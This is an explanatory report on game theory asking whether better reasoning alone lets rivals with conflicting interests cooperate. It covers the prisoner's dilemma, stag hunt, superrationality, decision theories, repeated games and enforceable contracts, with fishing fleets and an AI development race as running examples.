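# Can intelligence alone resolve coordination problems when interests conflict?

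## What is the question, and which games does it concern?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its best-known findings is that well-informed people who each choose sensibly can end up with a result they all dislike. People disagree about whether greater intelligence would solve this problem when interests conflict, most sharply when the bad result would kill everyone. Two invented cases show why the answer might depend on the game.

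Two fleets fish the same bay. If both keep to a modest catch, the stock renews itself and both make a decent living. But either fleet can do better by taking more, because it keeps all of the extra catch and bears only part of the damage. So both overfish, the stock shrinks, and both earn less than they would have if both had held back. This can happen even if both fleets understand the situation fully. Garrett Hardin made the pattern famous in 1968 with the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. He credited the example to the nineteenth-century economist William Foster Lloyd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

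Two laboratories are racing to complete the same experiment. The first to finish wins a great deal, but if either laboratory's experiment goes wrong, it kills everyone, including their own staff. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, describes a similar real case. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was a serious fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists calculated that the probability was small. If they had found that it was large, it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted to be first.

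The fishing case suggests that rationality cannot remove the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, which is the game the fleets are playing. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, states that intelligent agents who act rationally and in their own interest can collectively produce outcomes that none of them wants. In an old illustration, each soldier in a line of battle may reason that if the line is going to hold, it will hold without him, and if it is going to break, he will die for nothing by staying, so he is better off running either way. Braver or cleverer soldiers would still flee if they all acted on this reasoning.

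The laboratory case suggests that a sufficiently accurate shared risk model removes the problem for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparably final. A shared risk model is an estimate of how likely each course of action is to cause catastrophe, which all the actors hold and know the others hold. Much of the writing on this uses the example of the race to build artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay defending raising human intelligence, assumes that such a machine would kill everyone and argues that most leaders of the research would not want to build it if they understood this. On this view, smarter people see such dangers sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring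 a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They conclude that cooperating to control its development is in each state's own strategic interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more cautiously that going fast is not clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds.

Others think the danger changes very little. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, wrote in 2024 that any agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable, because governments alarmed enough to take the risk seriously would also understand how much power was at stake.

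The two general claims could both be true if the laboratories are not in a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore matters a good deal which game a given situation is, and explaining that requires some vocabulary.

### The basic vocabulary

The fishing case fits in a small table, which game theorists call a payoff matrix. Fleet A picks a row and fleet B picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. A fleet cooperates by keeping to the modest catch and defects by overfishing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

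| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff is a number that records how highly a player ranks an outcome. It reflects everything the player cares about, not just money or self-interest, so a captain who cares what happens to the other crew has different payoffs from one who doesn't, and may be playing a different game in the same situation. Only the order of the numbers matters in this matrix, so replacing every 3 with 300 would change nothing. The laboratory example will also require the relative sizes of the payoffs, because weighing a small chance of disaster against a likely prize depends on how bad the disaster is and how good the prize is.

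Four letters label the payoffs in any such matrix. T (temptation) is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates, R (reward) is what each gets if both cooperate, P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect, and S (sucker) is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S.

A *best response* is the move that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is a move that is the best response to everything the other player might do. Defecting is one here, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of moves in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing their move alone. Mutual overfishing is the only equilibrium in the bay. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving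 from mutual overfishing to mutual restraint would leave both captains better off, but they cannot get there if each plays a best response.

A fact is *common knowledge* among a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in the late 1960s and David Lewis the first full philosophical one in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. Two captains can each have read the same survey of the fish stock without knowing that the other has, so they agree about the fish but can still misjudge each other. A shared risk model, as defined above, rules out this gap because it requires each actor both to hold the estimate and to know that the others hold it. It does not by itself supply all the further levels that common knowledge requires.

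### Five games

The prisoner's dilemma is the oldest concern in this literature. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. Albert Tucker then came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The obstacle to cooperation is that each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

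In a game of pure coordination the players want only to match. Driving is the usual example.

| Pure coordination | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A drives on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A drives on the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers choose which side of the road to use, both keeping left and both keeping right are equally good equilibria. The only obstacle is that neither driver knows which side the other will choose, and a word or a road sign removes that uncertainty.

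The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone. Some writers call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and it is the outcome both players like best. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and players stay in it because each doubts that the other will hunt the stag.

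Chicken is the game of two drivers who head straight for each other, where cooperating means swerving.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player would rather yield than crash, but would much rather the other yielded. They can't reach the good outcome because each has a reason to hold out for a lopsided one in which only the other yields, and if both hold out, they crash.

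In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other does.

| Harmony | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Nothing in the payoffs stands in the way, so the players can miss the good outcome only by mistaking what the payoffs are.

Except for pure coordination, where neither move counts as cooperating, the games differ in the order of the same four payoffs, and two comparisons are enough to tell them apart. If T exceeds R, a player gains by exploiting someone who cooperates. If P exceeds S, a player protects itself by defecting against someone who defects. The prisoner's dilemma gives players both motives to defect, the stag hunt only the protective one, chicken only the exploitative one, and harmony neither.

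The same rivals can be in more than one of these games at once. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building an arsenal costs 1 and lets a country that has the only one take 2 from its rival. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. The decision to build is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire is a stag hunt, provided that each side could still retaliate after an attack. On the essay's illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, and a first strike against a peaceful rival is worth −2 because the rival hits back. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that refrains while the other strikes gets −5. A country does best to hold its fire if it expects its rival to do the same, but it does a little better by striking if it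 expects an attack.

Writers have proposed at least three of the five matrices for the race to build advanced AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. A reader who commented on the philosophy teacher's essay proposed a game named "Doomsday", in which every outcome except mutual restraint is equally ruinous for both sides. The teacher replied that this is harmony (a borderline version, since a player whose rival is going to strike anyway loses nothing more by striking too). They all describe the same race but differ over the payoffs, which depend partly on how probable the catastrophe is.

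### What "smarter" can mean

Someone who says that the two captains would stop overfishing if they were smarter could mean that they would reason better, following what they already know to its consequences and noticing options they had missed. It could mean that they would have better information, such as an accurate count of the fish, or that each would better predict what the other will do. It could also mean that they would have more power to commit, so that a captain who promised restraint would forfeit a large bond for breaking the promise. People also often mean that the captains would want something different, because they would care more about each other or about the bay in fifty years.

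Intelligence here means only better reasoning, better information and better prediction. This is close to the technical usage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where an economically rational player is one who can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them, and choose accordingly. That definition doesn't restrict which outcomes the player ranks highly or give the player a way to commit itself in advance.

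Commitment is a separate matter because it depends on the means available. The same encyclopedia entry retells the story of Cortés, who burned the ships on which his small force had landed in Mexico so that no reasoning could lead his soldiers to retreat. This changed the soldiers' options without making them more intelligent. Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who punishes anyone who breaks a promise, works in the same way on a larger scale. An intelligent person may well be the one who thinks of burning the ships, but the plan still requires ships that can be burned.

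Values are harder to separate from intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the sequel to the essay on raising human intelligence, draws the line in roughly the same place. It counts the ability to solve problems that are bottlenecked on cognition as intelligence, and it leaves out kindness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and determination. It also counts empathy and wisdom as intelligence, which shows how unclear the boundary is. This report treats working out what another person feels as prediction, and caring about it as a value. The earlier essay makes any such line harder to draw by arguing that values themselves rest on understanding, so that people who understood more might come to want better things. If they did, intelligence would be changing the payoffs, and the players would be in a different game. Whether intelligence tends to improve people's values is a separate question from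 what it can do for people whose values stay the same.

### Two senses of "coordination problem"

People use "coordination problem" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a game like the driving one, where everyone wants to make the same choice and no one minds which. In the broad sense, it means any situation in which a group misses an outcome all its members would prefer, which includes the overfished bay. The claim that intelligent people could solve their coordination problems by talking is safe when applied to choosing a side of the road, but strong and contested when applied to the bay.

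Games differ in whether the actors' interests conflict, meaning that they rank the possible outcomes differently even though they agree on all the facts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, sorts situations on this basis. In fully cooperative situations, whatever is good for one party is equally good for the others. In fully competitive ones, one party's gain is always another's loss. Most situations lie in between, and the course calls these mixed-motive. Its exercises include a group of people who fish the same lake to feed their families, and two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate and prefer slightly different places. The friends' case shows that matching problems and conflicts of interest can overlap, since both would rather meet than not but they disagree slightly about where.

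By this test, pure coordination involves no conflict, since both drivers rank the four outcomes identically. In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, the players disagree even about the best outcome, because each most prefers the one in which it alone defects. The stag hunt is harder to classify, and it matters because several of the writers above treat existential risk as a stag hunt. Both hunters rank catching the stag first, but they disagree about the lower-ranked outcomes. If A goes after a hare while B waits for the stag, the result is A's second best and B's worst. Each hunter therefore has something to fear from the other, even though they agree on the best outcome.

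## Can better reasoning alone make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that intelligence will solve coordination problems, because each player has a reason to defect even when they know all the facts. Most game theorists conclude that rational players will defect in a single round, however well they reason. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree and have proposed several ways to make cooperation rational, but each works only under some condition other than the players' intelligence.

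### Why defection dominates

A common choice of payoffs is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both players, as it was for the fishing fleets, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If B cooperates with probability x, A expects 3x from cooperating and 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + x, which is positive however likely B is to cooperate. So A gains nothing by predicting B more accurately, because every prediction leads to the same move.

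Common knowledge that both players are rational doesn't make cooperation rational, because the proof above assumes nothing about how B thinks. If A learns that B is rational, A can conclude only that B will defect too. As Tilley (1994) puts it, fully informed and rational players are "condemned to a jointly dispreferred outcome".

People often object that a decent person wouldn't defect against someone who had cooperated. The economist Ken Binmore replies, in *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction* (2007), that such a person isn't playing this game. If B cooperates, A's payoff is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, which means that she would choose to defect if she knew that B had cooperated. Critics complain that this makes the result a tautology, and Binmore answers that nobody objects to 2 + 2 = 4 for being one. He sees no paradox in the result. He thinks the failure to cooperate needs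 no explanation beyond the fact that the conditions for rational cooperation are missing.

Payoffs can reflect goals of any kind, so unselfish players can also face a prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example with two charitable funds that have $10,000 each. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both pay for street cleaning, each achieves 30,000 units by its own values. If both give to the climate, each achieves 40,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

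### A game in which deeper reasoning does harm

Extra reasoning doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, and the computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another game in which it makes the players worse off. Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose the quality of their part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so each agent's payoff is the lower of the two numbers, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower one. If they choose the same number, each gets half the bonus. The agents want nearly the same thing, and their payoffs never differ by more than 4.

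| Both choose | Each gets | An agent that drops by 1 gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

Whatever number they share, either agent gains 1 by going one lower, and the other loses 3. Choosing 7 is never a best response. It does worse than 6 if the other agent chooses 7 or 6, and if the other chooses 5 or less, some lower number does better than both 6 and 7. So rational agents don't choose 7. But once each knows that the other won't choose 7, the same argument rules out 6, then 5, and so on down to 0. Two agents that think only one step ahead choose 6 and get 8 each, while two that follow the reasoning to the end choose 0 and get 2 each.

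In this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge of rationality affects the outcome. Each further step down requires one more level of it (that the other agent is rational, that it knows I am, and so on), so this knowledge is what takes the agents to the bottom. Economists call the game the traveller's dilemma, and Kaushik Basu introduced it in 1994. Grading quality more finely would bring the agents' interests as close together as one likes without changing the result. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, shows a version with qualities up to 100 in which the payoffs fall from 111 each to 11 each, and he asks whether some human cognitive limitations protect people from such outcomes.

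### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought the standard analysis leaves out something the players know about each other. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each for a C or a D. Each answer would be played against the other nineteen, with the payoffs in the first table above paid in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

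Hofstadter hoped that the twenty players would each reason that they were all about equally bright and relying on reasoning alone. If reasoning settles the question, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13. The players would then all choose C and get $57 each, or all choose D and get $19 each, so each should prefer C. Hofstadter called people who reason this way, and count on each other to do so, *superrational*. Fourteen of the twenty defected. He also checked whether superrational players might do better by leaving the choice to chance. If two of them both cooperate with probability y, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3y − y², which is highest when y is 1, meaning they always cooperate.

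Hofstadter argues that this doesn't require telepathy by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to the division problem. Someone who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the others wrote, without supposing that their answers have changed. He thinks a player who finds a compelling argument for C likewise learns what equally good reasoners have already written.

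If reasoning settles the question identically for everyone, all the answers will match, but they won't necessarily all be C. Good reasoners who find the dominance argument sound will all write D, just as they all write 39. To get from "our answers will match" to "I should write C", a player has to treat her choice as one between the two matching outcomes. A different puzzle had already led philosophers to argue about whether that is legitimate.

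### The dilemma as a Newcomb problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million. But the contents are fixed before she chooses, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

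Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction, so nobody has to predict anything, as long as both prisoners are in the same predicament and tend to decide alike.

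Two theories of rational choice give different answers to both puzzles. Causal decision theorists consider only an action's effects, and A's choice has no effect on B's, so they defect. Evidential decision theorists also consider what an action is evidence of. They choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, which is cooperation if B is similar enough to A.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players resemble each other only slightly, provided mutual cooperation is valuable enough. Let q be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. Cooperating brings A 3 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3q. Defecting brings 1 with probability q and 5 with probability 1 − q, so it is worth 5 − 4q. Cooperating is therefore better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − S) / ((T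 − S) + (R − P)). It is 3/4 for the two fishing fleets and 0.5005 in Lewis's version, where a million dollars is at stake against a thousand.

The words "whichever choice A makes" matter because a high overall rate of matching choices isn't enough to justify cooperating. Suppose that nine people in ten defect, and that A has nothing special in common with B. Their choices will match 82% of the time, which is above the threshold, but only because nearly everyone defects. B has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating whatever A does, so A's choice gives her no evidence about what B will do, and even an evidential theorist would defect.

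Lewis would defect however alike the prisoners were. What each one does has no effect on whether he gets his million, so taking the $1,000 leaves him $1,000 better off. People who take one box see the puzzle as a choice between a million and a thousand, and Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that nobody has that choice. Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis resists the force of his own argument. Leslie imagines a universe whose two halves mirror each other, so that your double in the other half does whatever you do. If you want a bird killed over there, you only have to throw a stone at the matching bird here. Leslie says that you "quasi-cause" your double's throw without actually causing it, and that this is just as good for getting the bird killed.

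Conitzer describes a problem for causal decision theory from his work with Oesterheld. A causal decision theorist may pay $1 to open one of two boxes, or walk away. A predictor that is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box it expects her not to open. At least one box must contain $3, so she must consider at least one of them 50% or more likely to hold the money. That box seems worth at least $1.50 to her, so she pays the dollar. Three times in four, though, the predictor has foreseen her choice and left that box empty, so she gets back only 75 cents on average, and she can work this out in advance. Conitzer has also constructed a series of bets on which an evidential decision theorist is sure to lose.

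Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third view in 2017, called functional decision theory. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure is running. She cooperates with an exact copy of herself because the copy's move is an output of the same procedure. If their moves were correlated for some other reason, the correlation would give her no reason to cooperate. Suppose A thinks that B runs her procedure with probability s and otherwise defects. Her expected payoff is 3s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if s is above one third. If B would otherwise cooperate, she has more to gain by exploiting him, so s has to be above one half. Estimating s is difficult. Two copies of a program clearly run the same procedure, but there is no agreed test for whether two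 heads of government do.

### Are players who think alike still in a prisoner's dilemma?

Binmore calls the reasoning in Hofstadter's letter the fallacy of the twins. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, the players choose independently, so anyone who assumes that one player's choice will match the other's has given "a correct analysis of the wrong game". If the match were guaranteed, there would really be only one player. Making it probable doesn't help, because any correlation means that the players aren't choosing independently. He makes the same complaint about pundits who tell a voter to count the ten thousand people who think as she does. Even if they do think as she does, her decision to stay at home won't cause them to stay at home too.

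Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, traces the mistake to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved, about what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He would silently answer that he wasn't everybody. He accepts that what everyone else is doing can sometimes be a very good reason to do the same, but he doesn't think this applies in the prisoner's dilemma.

Defenders can reasonably reply that if the order of the payoffs defines the game, two people who think alike can be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can influence the other. Lewis accepted all of this and still argued for defecting, so the two sides disagree about more than what to call the game. They disagree about whether the evidence A's own choice gives her about what B will do is a reason for her to make that choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people routinely copy software, so an AI agent may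 well face this situation with a copy or near-copy of itself.

Binmore's objection succeeds against anyone who simply assumes that B tends to decide as A does. Whether B does depends on facts about both of them, and A can't bring those facts about by thinking harder.

### How alike are real rivals?

Hofstadter was also thinking of the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought the two countries were nearly interchangeable and that their people did not see the symmetry. But such rivals differ in ways that his letter to his friends carefully excluded.

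Hofstadter's friends all had the same options and payoffs, but fishing fleets may not. If one fleet has debts to pay and the other has none, a good reason for the first to overfish may not be a reason for the second. Two excellent reasoners can then reach different answers because their payoffs differ.

Differences in power have a similar effect. Suppose A is strong enough to get 2.5 when both defect, while B gets only 1. A's threshold rises from 5/7 to 10/11, and B's stays at 5/7. If both begin by thinking their choices will match with probability 0.8, B has reason to cooperate and A has reason to defect. But then their choices won't match, so the estimate of 0.8 was wrong, and when B realises this he defects as well.

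Rivals may also reason by different methods. An evidential theorist who knows that she faces a causal theorist should expect him to defect whatever she does, so she defects too. It would help if intelligent people all adopted the same theory, but experts still disagree. Lewis and Leslie understood the same argument but drew opposite conclusions from it, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that the question has been disputed since Nozick raised it. Lewis adds that defecting is rational on either theory when a partner is too unlike oneself or is likely to choose at random.

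Intelligence can even weaken players' confidence in each other. Hofstadter describes a game invented by the mathematician Robert Wolf, in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt, which should be easier than a prisoner's dilemma, but holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above one in ten. The chance falls below that if each of them is independently more than about 11% likely to push. A player who suspects that somebody might push has a reason to push too, and she then realizes that everybody else can see this. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he suspected that a group of amiable slow thinkers would do better in this game than a group of sharp logicians.

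### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) makes an argument that doesn't depend on similarity. Gauthier asked which *disposition* it is rational to have. A straightforward maximizer defects whenever that gives her a higher payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers get a payoff of 3 with each other, while straightforward maximizers get 1 with everyone. So a rational person would choose to be constrained, and Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to act on that disposition.

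Gauthier also considered what happens when people misjudge each other. Suppose two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate with probability g (otherwise both defect), and a straightforward maximizer tricks a constrained one into cooperating with probability e. If a fraction f of the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer expects 1 + 2gf − e(1 − f) from a random meeting, and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4ef. When half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better only if g is more than two and a half times e. When a tenth is constrained, g has to be more than six and a half times e. Greater intelligence could raise g by making people better judges of character, but it could also raise e by making them better liars.

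Binmore calls this kind of argument the transparent disposition fallacy. It assumes that rational people have the willpower to commit themselves in advance, and that others can read them well enough to know they have done so. If both were true, he says, politicians would be incorruptible and nobody could play poker. Even then, people who choose dispositions in full view of each other are playing a different game. Choosing the cooperative disposition may be rational in that game, but this doesn't make cooperation rational in the original one.

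Gauthier's defenders can answer that people do develop characters and that others respond to them. This seems right, but it doesn't help the case for intelligence. A constrained maximizer who is sure that her partner will cooperate could still get 5 by defecting, so she needs some form of commitment to stop her. Her partner must also be able to tell what she is disposed to do. Computer programs that can read each other's code come closer to meeting both conditions than people do.

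### Reasoning as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden thought that the standard analysis begins with the wrong question, "what should I do?", when members of a team often ask "what should we do?". A team reasoner works out which combination of moves is best for the group and then does her part in it. In the first table above, the payoffs total 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so a team reasoner who wants the largest total cooperates.

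The best argument for team reasoning comes from a game without conflict. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost anyone would choose High, but this is hard to explain with the usual theory. High is the best response only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position, so both choosing Low is also an equilibrium. A player who asks what *we* should do can easily choose High, because both players get the most when both choose it.

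Binmore's objection that the argument analyzes the wrong game applies here too. A player who cares about the total has different payoffs from those in the table. Cooperating is then best for her whatever the other player does, which makes the game a harmony game. Team reasoning involves more than a change of values, because players in the High and Low game already want the same thing and still have to think as a "we" to be sure of getting it. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a player also has to put the group's ranking of the outcomes ahead of her own, and that is the main reason she cooperates.

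Neither economist thought that intelligence alone would make someone reason this way. Bacharach held that whether a person thinks of herself as part of a "we" depends on how the situation strikes her before she reasons about what to do. Sugden held that she also needs some assurance that the others are reasoning in the same way, because a captain who cooperates alone gets 0. Two rivals could both understand the theory perfectly and agree on what would be best for the pair without either thinking of the pair as a team.

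## What can intelligent actors add to the game so that cooperation pays?

Players who can't reason their way out of a prisoner's dilemma may still be able to change it into a different game. The two captains could arrange to fish the same bay year after year, sign a contract with penalties, or show each other the exact instructions that their crews will follow. Binmore's complaint about analysing the wrong game doesn't apply to these arrangements, because they are meant to change the game. But each arrangement requires something that the players may not have, however well they think.

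### Repetition

Suppose the captains play the dilemma every season, with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Repetition doesn't help if both know which season will be the last. In that season they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the season before can change that, they defect then too. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of university lecture notes, points out that this argument, called backward induction, extends back to the first season.

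Cooperation becomes possible when the game has no known end. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one season from now compared with the same payoff today. It is lower for players who are impatient or who think the game may stop. A captain who cares about next season as much as this one but sees a 10% chance that the fishery will close in between has a discount factor of 0.9.

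The simplest strategy that supports cooperation is *grim trigger*. A player who follows it cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on defects forever. If both captains follow it, each gets R every season, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A captain who defects gets T once and P in every later season, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

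Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A defector gains 2 this season and loses 2 in every later season, so defecting is worthwhile only if the later seasons together count for less than this one. The threat is also credible, because once both captains have switched to defecting, neither can do better by switching back alone.

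The calculation assumes that each captain sees at once what the other has done. If a defector can go undetected for k seasons, he gets T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A captain who could hide his overfishing for ten seasons would be deterred only if his discount factor were at least 0.93.

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. The version that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach in their online course applies to any combination of moves that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single-round game. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which they play that combination in every round. Stronger versions cover any average payoffs that the players can jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on him. In this dilemma that minimum is 1, which a captain can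 always get by defecting.

The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. A might defect every other season while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern would lead both to defect forever, leaving B with 1 a season, B does better to keep cooperating as long as his discount factor is at least about 0.85. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Game Theory 101's *The Folk Theorem*, a lecture in another online course, states that the repeated dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. Even players clever enough to identify all of them may not know which one the other expects.

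Grim trigger also requires that the victim of a defection can hit back. Suppose that with probability h a defection is decisive, meaning that the other player can never retaliate and the defector gets T in every later round. The condition for cooperation then becomes

δ(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If h is one half, cooperation requires a discount factor of 1, so no player who discounts the future at all would cooperate. A state that expects its new weapon to settle the contest permanently therefore has little reason to fear what its rival will do next year. A race with a finishing line has a similar problem. Two laboratories can reward each other for months of restraint in the early stages, but whichever takes the final step may not face another round, or may no longer care about it.

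If a defection could kill both players, the risk of losing all the later rounds may well deter a player from defecting. But she would then be afraid of the catastrophe rather than the other player's response, so she would have the same reason not to defect in a game played once.

### Enforceable agreements

A contract can work in a single round. Suppose the captains agree that an outside authority will impose a fine worth 3 units of payoff on anyone who defects.

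| Dilemma with a fine of 3 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, and the game is harmony. To have this effect, the fine must exceed both the exploitative motive to defect (T − R, which is 2 here) and the protective one (P − S, which is 1). A fine of 1.5 removes only the protective motive and turns the dilemma into chicken. The fine must also be larger when defectors are less likely to be caught. If the authority catches one in ten, the fine must be more than 20.

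The fine can also go to the other player. If a lone defector pays 3 to the player she exploited, she ends up with 2 and he gets 3. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is still dominant. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) uses the more general result that a suitable contract of side payments can make any chosen combination of moves dominant.

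A large enough fine therefore leaves only one equilibrium, which repetition can't do. But somebody has to detect the defection, judge it and collect the money, and the players have to set up this arrangement. Economists have often assumed that they would. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, one with no possible Pareto improvement.

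Dixit and Olson, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2000), argue that this overlooks an earlier decision. If agreements are really voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part in the bargaining at all. In their model of a public good (something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it), the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient equilibrium disappears if taking part carries even a very small cost. The paper ends by outlining a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency.

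An example of Okada's shows why a rational person might stay out of an agreement to cooperate. Three players have one unit of money each, and every unit contributed to a public good returns 0.6 to each of the three. A player who contributes alone loses money, since she gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. If all three sign a contract to contribute everything, each ends up with 1.8. If only two sign, they still gain by contributing, because each unit costs 1 and returns 1.2 to the pair. They end up with 1.2 each, while the outsider keeps her own unit and also receives 1.2, for a total of 2.2. Each player would therefore prefer that the other two sign without her.

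Okada thinks the bargaining can continue from here. With one player outside, the three payoffs add up to 4.6, and full cooperation would bring 5.4, so all three could gain by negotiating again. The two insiders can foresee that signing a contract now would leave the outsider in a strong position, so they do better to sign nothing and start again on equal terms, which gets them 1.8 each. The outsider then gains nothing by staying out. Okada proves that if the talks are sufficiently unlikely to break off between rounds, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately.

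His proof assumes that any contract the players sign is binding, so the means of enforcement must already exist. It also assumes that delay does the players almost no harm. The captains may be able to wait if the fish stock is declining slowly, but laboratories that expect to finish their experiment within weeks may not.

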